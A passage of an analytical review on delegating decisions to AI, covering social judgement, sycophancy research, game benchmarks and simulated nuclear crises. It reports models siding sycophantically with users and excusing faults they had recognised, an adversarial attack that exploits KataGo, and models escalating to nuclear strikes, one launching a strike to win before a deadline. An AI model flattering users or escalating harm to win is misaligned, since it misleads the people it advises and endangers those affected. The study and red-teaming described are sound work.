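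A deceptive agent would also need to be able to plan how to give someone a false belief. The study tested whether models could do this when told to, not whether they would do it unasked. Its characters were also unusually easy to manage, because they went wherever the model sent them and had no aims of their own. Players in social deduction games, by contrast, lie about which side they are on. Even a cooperative patient may not act as the model planned, and might throw away the letter about the new tablets without opening it.

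## Do models act well on what they understand about people?

Knowing what people think isn't enough to decide how to treat them. Suppose Priya, who works in a warehouse, complains to her manager that her colleague Tom called her useless and threw a scanner at her. The manager has to decide whether to dismiss Tom. The manager needs some insight into both of them, but also a view of what the company owes Tom and the patience to find out whether the complaint is true. Some philosophers think today's kind of AI could not make such a decision well, whatever its scores on tests of emotional intelligence, because it doesn't care what happens to Tom.

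### Judgement and having something at stake

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes this argument in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is manipulating representations, such as logical symbols or the numbers inside a neural network, and Smith grants that modern systems do it impressively. Judgement is a seasoned ability to think with an open mind and act as the circumstances require.

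- Judgement requires checking one's picture of the world against the world itself, and giving up the picture when it doesn't fit.
- Only a system that cares about the truth, and has something to lose, will do this.
- AI systems just manipulate the representations they receive, and have nothing to lose.

Smith concludes that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will not give such systems judgement, which is a claim of principle.

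Smith illustrates the first premise with a cup of coffee. If it seemed to leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. Doctors reason the same way, and a system that accepted every reading would be dangerous. When a blood test shows a potassium level that should have killed a patient who is sitting there chatting, the doctor suspects a spoiled sample and orders another test.

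The second premise is much weaker. Caring may explain why the doctor repeats the test, but a system could also repeat it because its training rewarded catching bad readings. Having something to lose can even make judgement worse. A manager might dismiss Tom quickly for fear of a lawsuit from Priya, or ignore the complaint because Tom is a friend. Smith could answer that good judges care more about the truth than about their own interests, but then it's unclear why they need to have something to lose.

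### Moral knowledge from relationships

DeVita emphasises experience in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* For DeVita, a high-stakes decision has a factual side and a moral side, which concerns how to treat people and what we owe them. Whoever decides has to keep combining the two as the situation changes, as doctors do when a motorway pile-up sends an emergency room more casualties than it can treat at once. DeVita argues that this takes "relational moral knowledge", the dispositions that people build up by living among other people, and that a machine can't gain this knowledge because it can't have those relationships.

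DeVita considers an objection based on work by the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and J. A. Skorburg, who think a system could learn from human judgements instead. To decide who gets a donated kidney, for example, it would use surveys to learn which features people consider relevant, such as age and time on the waiting list. Its designers would add ethical rules and correct the data for bias.

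DeVita has three replies. People sometimes rightly break a rule when something new comes up, so their past judgements may not show what to do next. The people in a data set may also have been wrong about what was right. And a complete list of relevant features doesn't determine how much each should count, for instance whether a patient's health matters more than their time on the waiting list.

The second and third replies apply to human decision-makers too. Doctors also learn their ethics from fallible people and disagree about who should get a kidney. These replies show that moral decisions are hard, but not that machines must be worse at them. The claim about relationships also needs more support. DeVita finds it hard to imagine how a machine could acquire relational knowledge, but language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about how people treat each other. We still need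 to test whether this second-hand knowledge is enough.

### Judging by conduct

Patients usually judge surgeons by their training and record, without asking for proof that they care. We should likewise be able to assess an AI system's conduct without settling what lies behind it. If a system handled complaints more fairly and accurately than most managers do, Tom would gain little from a manager who cared about him but got the facts wrong.

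DeVita's point about novel cases is a good objection, because a record only covers situations that have already come up. When someone has treated people decently for years, we expect them to be decent in a situation nobody foresaw, because we know roughly how human character works. We have less reason to expect this of a language model. In one of the causal reasoning tests, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers deleted one word.

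But this is now a claim about reliability, which tests on unfamiliar cases can support or weaken.

### What annotators criticised

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 models behaved in 5,702 invented social situations. In one, Alex meets Jamie, a former colleague, for coffee. Alex left to start a company that has just raised money, and Jamie has been working weekends in a department that is losing staff. The model plays Alex. It first writes what the two of them feel, want or know, and then gives Alex's reply.

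Annotators compared two models' answers at a time, without knowing which models had written them, and explained their preferences in writing. The researchers collected 17,676 votes and used them to rank the models, with GPT-5.1 first. They also grouped the written comments into 100 themes. Six of the ten most common themes concerned behaviour, such as whether a reply calmed a conflict or moved a problem towards a solution. Criticism outnumbered praise on nearly all the common themes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models already perceive social cues and that their main weakness is in acting on them.

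Their data supports this less clearly than they suggest. They classified 60 of the 100 themes as concerning behaviour, so we would expect six of the top ten to be behaviour themes even if these came up no more often than the others. The comments on how models reasoned about people's mental states were also overwhelmingly negative. And the guidelines told annotators to prefer a correct analysis only if it led to better behaviour, so their judgements of analysis and behaviour were not independent.

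The ranking also can't show how models compare with people, because no people wrote competing replies. Each model gave only one reply per scene, so it never had to deal with the other person's reaction. The researchers excluded serious crimes, major betrayals and irreversible losses such as bankruptcy, the situations where delegation is most worrying.

A smaller result suggests that, for now, models are poor judges of social conduct, which matters to anyone who plans to have one AI system check another's decisions. In a sample of 152 comparisons, individual annotators agreed with the experts' verdict 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models agreed 43% to 45% of the time, when guessing among the four possible verdicts would give 25%. The annotators had detailed guidelines and worked examples, so fuller instructions might help the models.

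### Measuring the step from inference to action

Researchers have to score understanding and action separately to find out whether a model fails to understand people or fails to act on what it understands. Slater and colleagues did this in their experiment with characters and laptops, and found a large gap between the two scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro but none for GPT-5. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) breaks the action into smaller steps.

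In their game, one agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward. A second agent doesn't know, and after ten rounds it gets whichever box it is closer to. Depending on the trial, the first agent has to guide the second to the reward or lead it away, using movement, gaze, facial expression and three short exchanges of speech.

The main score records whether the second agent ended up where it should have. Other scores help locate the failure by measuring whether the first agent's movements and gaze pointed consistently towards or away from the reward, and whether the second agent's choice followed those signals. Most of the 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, failed at the first step because their signals had no clear direction. Even when the signals were clear, the second agent failed to act on them. Several models tended to choose the box in the same position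 whatever the first agent did. A hybrid system with a separate module for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition, so the task was possible.

The method is useful, but the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. Yan and colleagues tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and left out the leading commercial ones. A small model might also fail because it can't navigate a virtual room, rather than because it misunderstands people.

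Neither of these studies had models interact with real people. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, reviewed 113 works to see how often researchers had tested forecasts of what a real person would do. An evaluation qualified if the system or the researchers chose an action, a person responded to it, and the researchers compared that response with a forecast. Only two works had a main evaluation that qualified, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models contained such an experiment.

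A model that chooses moves in a negotiation faces the same problem as with the hospital records. People may make a concession when they already expect to reach agreement, so a model trained on recorded negotiations may learn to predict that concessions bring agreement. It has learned P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after conversation h and move a in the records. To choose a move, a negotiator needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of Y after h if the negotiator intervenes to make move a.

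Jiang and Wang propose an experiment to test this. At a fixed point in a negotiation, the system forecasts the chance that the other person would accept after each of two messages. One message makes a concession, and the other repeats the offer with a justification. A coin toss decides which one to send. The error is the squared difference between the forecast for that message and the result, where acceptance counts as 1 and anything else as 0. A forecast of 80% has an error of 0.04 if the person accepts and 0.64 if they don't.

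To pass, the forecasts have to beat two simpler predictors. One uses the conversation but not which message the person will get. The other uses only each message's average success rate. Beating both would show that the system can predict, at least in part, how a particular message will affect a particular person.

Jiang and Wang stress that a lack of tests doesn't mean models lack the ability. Their search was also incomplete, and they found the two qualifying works only when they looked for them specifically. Even accurate forecasts wouldn't guarantee good decisions. In the tutoring study, the forecasts improved, but the teaching strategy chosen with them got worse results.

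### Siding with the person who asks

People who ask for advice about a conflict usually describe it from their own side, and models often take that side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided against the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, in 47% of the answers that took a clear position.

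The researchers then tested how such endorsement affects people. They asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it in a live chat with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got endorsement were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of the endorsed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group. The endorsed group also trusted the model more and was more willing to use it again.

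Every participant received AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether endorsement made people less willing to repair the conflict or disapproval made them more willing. Nobody heard the other party's account either, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But the models had no information to identify these participants, so advice that usually endorses the user will often be wrong.

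*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people tasks such as choosing investments or dividing money with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to the model brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount the flattery and still learn something useful.

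This is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't always push people to extremes. The finding may not apply to personal conflicts, where the model has only the user's account. It is also less reassuring about delegation, because when a system acts alone, no user is there to correct for its bias.

More recent models still side with both parties to a conflict, depending on who asks. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models two versions of each of 1,000 conflicts, one from each party, and asked whether the writer was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both parties they were not at fault in 82.3% of the conflicts when accessed through the programming interface that developers use to build it into their own products, but in 43.0% when accessed through the consumer app. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher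 in the app than through the programming interface.

These rates probably overstate the bias, because the models had to choose between guilty and not guilty, and someone who thought neither party had behaved very badly would also find both not guilty. But the differences are large enough that companies should test a model in the form they will use.

Some models apparently recognise a fault and then excuse it. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged forum posts independently and then in a setting that invited sycophancy. GPT-5 switched from "wrong" to "not wrong" at a rate of 40.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 27.7%. Similarly, when the managers requested help with a plan, models left out causal doubts that they could raise when asked.

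Training can reduce the problem, which suggests that it isn't a fundamental limit. Anthropic studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance, using a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall but 25% of those about relationships. After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in that area, and it also improved in others. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, so an outside test would be welcome.

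### Deciding what to do about Tom

Suppose the warehouse manager pastes Priya's complaint into an AI system and asks whether to dismiss Tom. The system first has to work out what might have happened. Tom may have thrown the scanner at Priya, or he may have thrown it at a bench in frustration. Priya may sincerely believe he threw it at her even if he threw it at the bench.

The complaint isn't enough to settle this, but a model may give a definite answer anyway. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports that when three models interpreted ambiguous social situations, only 9 of their 72 responses left the ambiguity open. A confident account of Tom's bad temper could do real harm, because the manager might act on it.

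However good the system is at reading people, it can't know what Tom would have said. The manager may also have left something out, such as an earlier quarrel with Tom. Before recommending anything, the system should ask for Tom's account and those of any witnesses.

Once the system has both sides, it still has to avoid favouring the person asking. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a remedy on 60 disputes, including workplace conflicts. The researchers wrote up the same facts from each party's point of view and always gave the models both versions. A model could then consult a copy of itself that had not been told which party was the user. The two models tested mostly left the final decision to the copy. A company could similarly hide who asked for the recommendation, but this helps only if someone has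 already taken Tom's statement.

Even if everyone agrees that Tom threw the scanner at Priya, the facts alone don't determine the penalty. The company's rules may call for dismissal, but it may have only warned another worker for something similar last year. Priya is also entitled to be safe at work. This is DeVita's problem of how much each consideration should count, and a human manager faces it too. The company can settle part of it in advance, for example by requiring similar penalties for similar acts. The system would still have to notice when a case differs in a way that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee, for example if Priya had been threatening Tom for months.

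The manager also needs to know what each option would lead to. Company records could make warnings look more effective than they are, if managers gave them mainly to people they expected to improve. The system would need to predict how Tom would respond to a warning, and Jiang and Wang found no direct tests of that ability in language models. A company can't ethically choose whom to dismiss at random, but it could test the system's forecasts on smaller choices, such as which of two reasonable messages to send after a minor dispute.

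Testing for one-sidedness is easier. The company could give the system resolved complaints, presenting the same facts once as a request from the manager and once as an appeal from the employee. If the recommendation often changes, the system should not be dismissing anyone without review. Consistent recommendations can still be wrong, so the company would also have to check whether they are right.

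## How well do AI systems play competitive games?

Unlike Tom and Priya, who may each leave something out of their accounts, competitors study the company's system to find out how to beat it. Games are the easiest place to measure how AI systems cope with such opponents, because the rules are fixed and everyone can see who won.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same time. Ann wins a point from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a point from Ann if they don't. Suppose Ann shows heads 60% of the time. Once Ben notices, he can show tails every round. He will win 60% of the rounds and lose 40%, so Ann will lose 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round on average.

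If Ann shows heads or tails at random with equal chances, she loses nothing on average, whatever Ben does. When both of them play this way, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. A player who shows heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|, which is 0 for the even mix, 0.2 for Ann's original habit and 1 for someone who always shows heads.

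The even mix is safe, but it never takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Ben earns 0.2 points a round by showing tails against Ann's habit and nothing by mixing evenly. But if Ann sees what he is doing and switches to tails, he loses a point every round.

Breaking even against a perfect player is also weak evidence of skill. Someone who always shows heads breaks even on average against an opponent who randomly shows heads or tails with equal probability, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. Equilibrium play is guaranteed to be safe only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. With more players, or when both sides can gain, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still do badly if the others don't.

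### Programs built for one game

AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search explored how the game might continue after each suggestion. Training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices of move and the game's final result. After millions of games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

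Poker is harder in one respect, because players can't see each other's cards. A program that bets only on strong hands reveals when its hand is strong. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019, played against copies of itself, calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, and made the better actions more likely in future. In two-player poker, this method gets steadily closer to an equilibrium. It isn't guaranteed to do so with six players, but Pluribus still won clearly over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time.

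AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, was developed by training a league of programs against each other. The main programs trained to beat every opponent. Others, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs, which then practised against them. AlphaStar eventually placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Diplomacy adds negotiation. Its seven players make private promises and then move simultaneously, and the rules don't oblige them to keep their word. A program that practises only against copies of itself can develop habits that people don't understand, so Meta kept the planning of its program Cicero (2022) close to recorded human play. A language model trained on players' messages then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

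These programs show that a system trained on data can outwit people. Only narrower claims about the limits of such systems are still defensible, for instance that their success depends on fixed rules and a chance to practise millions of times.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They kept KataGo unchanged while the attacker played it repeatedly. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

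The attacker's main trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo usually did not treat the ring as endangered until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

Pelrine, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. The first trained KataGo on hand-made positions that contained the trap, the second trained it against a series of new attackers that had each learned to beat its latest version, and the third replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same trap.

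KataGo would beat almost anyone who simply tried to play good Go, so its average results did not reveal the flaw that made it extremely exploitable. This kind of unreliability is especially troublesome because opponents will look for the cases where the system fails. For example, someone who wants pills to resell could try different stories on a prescribing system until one works. If a thousand clinics use the same system, that story will probably work in all of them, whereas a thousand doctors would have different blind spots.

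KataGo's attackers had advantages that a reseller lacks. They could play as many games as they liked and consult KataGo's network while planning their moves. A clinic can limit repeated requests and watch for odd ones. But Pelrine's wins show that once somebody has found a flaw, other people can exploit it without those advantages.

### Language models at unfamiliar card games

Unlike these specialised programs, language models can attempt any game whose rules fit in a prompt, and their training data includes a great deal about the famous ones. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests skill instead of memory by using a program that generates new two-player betting games. In one of these games, each player has three hidden cards and ten chips. Between rounds of betting, a player may peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of losing a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum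 of its ranks, except that each king subtracts three points.

Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and the other three in September. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats in between, to even out the luck of the cards. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished about three chips per game ahead of the worst, Llama 3.3 70B. Astra's lead over the next three models was small enough to be due to chance.

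The researchers also computed an equilibrium for 27 of the games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be easy to exploit, as matching pennies shows, so it matters whether the models randomise when they should. For each situation where the equilibrium requires a random choice, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times. No model mixed its answers as the equilibrium requires. Astra gave the same answer all ten times in 91% of these situations.

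The habit does little harm in these games. An opponent who knew about it could gain roughly 0.02 chips per deal against Astra and 0.06 on average against the top models, assuming they otherwise played perfectly. In matching pennies, a player with the same habit would lose a full point every round.

The solved games were mostly the easier ones, because most of the others were too large to solve on one machine. In the hardest third, the researchers could compare individual decisions with the equilibrium in only two of 16 games. Astra chose a best action at least 98.6% of the time at every difficulty level they could score, but most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest games. The study included no human players, so it doesn't show how these models compare with good card players.

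### Adapting to the opponent

A perfect strategy can lose to a bad player if it doesn't allow for that player's peculiarities. One of the *GENSTRAT* games uses three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, the holder of the jack bluffs 9 times in 13, which leaves the holder of the queen no better off calling than folding. Astra worked this out and then bluffed against Llama, but Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra ranked first overall but scored below average on this game.

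Each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, so Astra had almost no way to learn that Llama always called. In another experiment, models played against fixed programs, sometimes with a description of the program in the rulebook and sometimes without. On five solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues scored the models from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored about 1 with the description and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 and 0.71. These models can exploit an opponent almost perfectly when told its strategy, but the experiment did not test whether they could work out that strategy over many rounds.

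Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. However, learning how a game works is easier than learning how an opponent thinks, because the game doesn't change in response to the player.

### Broken rules and shifting rankings

The 50 games came with a menu of legal actions, and the worst model failed to choose one on only 0.33% of its moves. Agents that have to keep track of the rules themselves have done much worse. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a 2025 competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that points a partner to certain words on the board without using any of them. In the final stage, 38.6% of Codenames games ended with an illegal clue. In Secret Mafia, where a hidden minority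 tries to eliminate everyone else, 50.3% of games contained at least one error, such as trying to protect a player who was already out.

These errors distorted the rankings. An agent could rise in the Secret Mafia rankings by playing legally while its opponents made errors, whether or not it was good at spotting liars. The results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players only choose to cooperate or defect, are easier to trust because there were no errors.

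Many teams gave their models scaffolding, which is extra code and instructions that, for example, track who is still in the game. This didn't always help. One team's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% when it added a module for memory and deduction, then rose to 45% after the team trained the model to use the module. Across the other three games, a model with only 8 billion parameters that was trained on the games finished ahead of GPT-5, which was only prompted. For one narrow kind of contest, training a small model may therefore work better than renting a large one.

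Detecting deception was harder than practising it. One team's agent won at least 88% of its games as a member of the Mafia but only 16% as a villager, who has to work out who is lying. Improvements to the agent's design raised its win rate as a villager to 60%. Several teams also found their models reluctant to tell outright lies as Mafia. That reluctance is a handicap in this game, but it is a good quality in most agents that deal with patients or customers.

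Time pressure can reverse a ranking. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had models fight a small war on a map where each side sees only part of the field. Their benchmark is called STAR. When the models could think for as long as they liked, versions trained to reason won far more often than their siblings:

| Model family | Games won by the reasoning version | Games won by the other version |
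|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 100% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.0% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 7.7% |

When the war game ran in real time, the slower reasoning models often lost to faster ones. The turn-based ranking included no GPT-5, Claude or Gemini model, so it is better evidence that reasoning helps than of how well the best models play. Still, the reversal suggests that an agent chosen for a fast market because it did well in an untimed test may perform poorly there.

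A model can also win without ranking highly on the skills that are supposed to produce wins. In *Poker Arena*, seven leading models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands of Texas hold'em. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and came first in 14 sessions, about twice as many as an average player would. Yet it ranked only fifth on the mean of nine measures of skill, such as how well it sized its bets. The researchers explain this by saying that consistency across all nine matters more than excelling at one. The nine measures may also leave out something that wins money. A memory that lasted between sessions helped some models and hurt others, much as scaffolding did in the 2025 competition.

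Google's Game Arena, a public platform run with its subsidiary Kaggle, ranks models in several games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, February 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, a game much like Secret Mafia. Kelly works for Google, which makes these models, but the matches are public. A more important limitation is that the ranking compares models only with one another, so a top-ranked model may still play poorly.

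### Why the chess results seem to disagree

Kelly described a large improvement in chess between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. But *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models over more than 800 games and found that none could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs. Some lost to a program that chose its moves at random.

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Liu and colleagues first released the paper in September 2025, although it appeared at a conference in July 2026. The strongest models it tested were OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it did not test the generation that Kelly praised. In August 2025, after Game Arena's first chess tournament, a columnist in The Spectator also thought that language models lacked the necessary ability.

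Playing conditions also affect the results. Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning models at most 16,384 tokens per move (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the others 4,096. These limits are low for a model that has to describe a chessboard in words. The models that lost to random play mostly lost because they failed to produce a legal move in the required format, even though most of them were given a list of legal moves. This is a serious fault in an agent, but it is a different problem from bad strategy.

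"Human amateur" also covers a wide range of skill. Maia-1100 has a rating of about 1600 on the chess site Lichess, which Liu and colleagues describe as roughly average for the people who play there. A model that loses to Maia-1100 can still beat most people who only know the rules.

*LLM Chess*, a leaderboard that has run since 2024, shows how quickly models have improved. In its first year, most models playing against an opponent that moved at random either broke the rules or shuffled pieces until the 200-move limit. By 2025, reasoning models had become good enough that the leaderboard needed a real chess engine as an opponent. Doroshenko (2026), a summary of benchmark results in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a rating of 1869 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a chess leaderboard in April 2026. This is higher than Maia's 1600, but the two figures may not be comparable because each rating depends on the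 opponents a player has faced.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, tested AI models on 100 new chess positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025 the best model found fewer than 40% of these moves. Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried a sample of 20 positions and found between 40% and 75%. The sample was slightly harder than the full set, so all five probably did better than the best model. Twenty positions are too few to rank the players against each other, and the player rated 2265 found only 50% while one rated 2035 found 75%.

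These comparisons are a year old, and models have improved at other strategy games since then. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported that frontier models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, they could barely win this single-player card game. But there is no known match from late 2026 in which a leading general-purpose model played experts at chess, poker or Diplomacy. Google brought in the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and three poker experts for its Game Arena broadcasts in February, but as commentators, not opponents. For now, the claim that language models can outplay skilled people rests on the specialised programs, which are different systems from general-purpose models.

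A language model can also play well by using a specialised program. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a small model that contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Queen is rated 2697, which is grandmaster strength. Without the engine's network, the remaining language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. If the whole system plays well, it hardly matters for delegation which component finds the moves, but nobody has built an engine for price wars or for telling honest patients from dishonest ones.

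### From games to open competition

Some of this skill carries over to new contests. A model's strength in the 50 betting games predicted its strength in six different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, and the betting games remained a good predictor after Shadarevian and colleagues allowed for the models' general ability. Tests like these could help a company choose between agents. However, they only show how models rank against each other, and the best model could still have weaknesses that none of the others could exploit.

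The value of being unpredictable carries over too. Suppose a clinic can phone a patient's previous doctor to check a request for painkillers, but hasn't time to check them all. If the system always checks new patients and never checks old ones, a reseller will soon arrange to be an old one. Random checks avoid this. Say that a false request earns the reseller $100 if it succeeds and costs $400 if the clinic catches it. If the clinic checks a share q of all requests, the reseller's average gain is

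100 × (1 − q) − 400 × q

This falls to zero when q is 20%, so checking a random fifth of requests is enough to make fraud unprofitable.

The models in the card games rarely varied their answers, so a language model choosing which requests to check may not choose at random. An easy fix is to have the model set the share of requests to check and an ordinary random number generator pick them.

The payoffs are much harder to know. The clinic has to guess what the pills are worth to a reseller, and if a false request earns $400 instead of $100, the clinic needs to check half of all requests. In the solved games, the researchers could compute an equilibrium because the rules set the value of every outcome. A firm in a price war doesn't know its rival's costs or how large a loss the rival's owners will tolerate. One firm's gain may not even be the other's loss, since both can be ruined.

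AI systems also have fewer chances to practice real-world strategy. KataGo and AlphaStar learned from enormous numbers of games, whereas a price war takes months and nobody can replay it. Simulations of business competition and nuclear crises offer some practice, but the opponents in them can do only what the designers allowed for.

Clinics and companies can still copy the way AlphaStar's designers used exploiters. Before delegating any decisions, a clinic could pay people to try to get pills from the system under false pretences, and repeat the test after every repair. The Go results suggest that the first repair will stop the tricks already found but leave similar ones. Even a long series of tests covers only the moves that the testers think of, and a real opponent can try others, such as bribing the receptionist who answers when the clinic phones to check.

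## How do models behave in simulated military crises?

In a war, the other side hides or fakes the information a decision depends on, and people on the same side may disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI therefore makes human judgement more important in war.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In Georgia Tech's summary of their argument, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about which action best fits one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable because a prediction is of little use without them.

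Suppose an image classifier gives a 90% chance that a truck carries missiles and a 10% chance that it carries refugees. Let B be the benefit of destroying missiles, C the harm of killing refugees and p the probability of missiles. Firing is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

A commander who counts the harm as four times the benefit should fire when the probability is above 80%, as it is here. One who counts it as 19 times the benefit needs 95% and should hold fire. A better classifier wouldn't show which commander has the right values. Data are also scarcer in war than in business, and no two states have ever fought a nuclear war against each other.

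Goldfarb and Lindsay make a good argument against expecting better prediction to remove the hard choices from war, but it doesn't show that a machine could never make those choices well. They treat AI mainly as a source of predictions, but a language model will also recommend an action and explain why, so researchers can test its judgement too.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, argued in 2021 that AI systems lack the bodies and emotions that shape human strategic judgement, for better and for worse. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he points to the intense fear behind Kennedy's and Khrushchev's decisions in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Models may lack that fear, although Payne allows that they could learn some emotional biases from human language. Neither his argument nor Smith's claim that judgement requires having something to lose establishes that machines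 must judge worse, since fear can also drive a leader to strike first.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In Payne's 2026 study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers, with a model in charge of each country. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

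On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose both a move to announce (the signal) and a move to make (the action). Both sides moved at the same time. Payne recorded signals and actions separately to measure how often the models did what they had announced.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Each action had a value that the models couldn't see, such as 0 for returning to the start, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident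 knew it was unintended.

The rules rewarded escalation. The side with the higher-valued action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. The share with an actual strike may be lower, because two of the options above that level are only threats. Payne notes that in three cases such threats came before any nuclear use.

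All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into full-scale attacks. Gemini chose it deliberately the third time, in a scenario where, according to the instructions, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". No model chose a concession, even when it was losing.

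### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table shows each model's wins against other models and the average value of its actions.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
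| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

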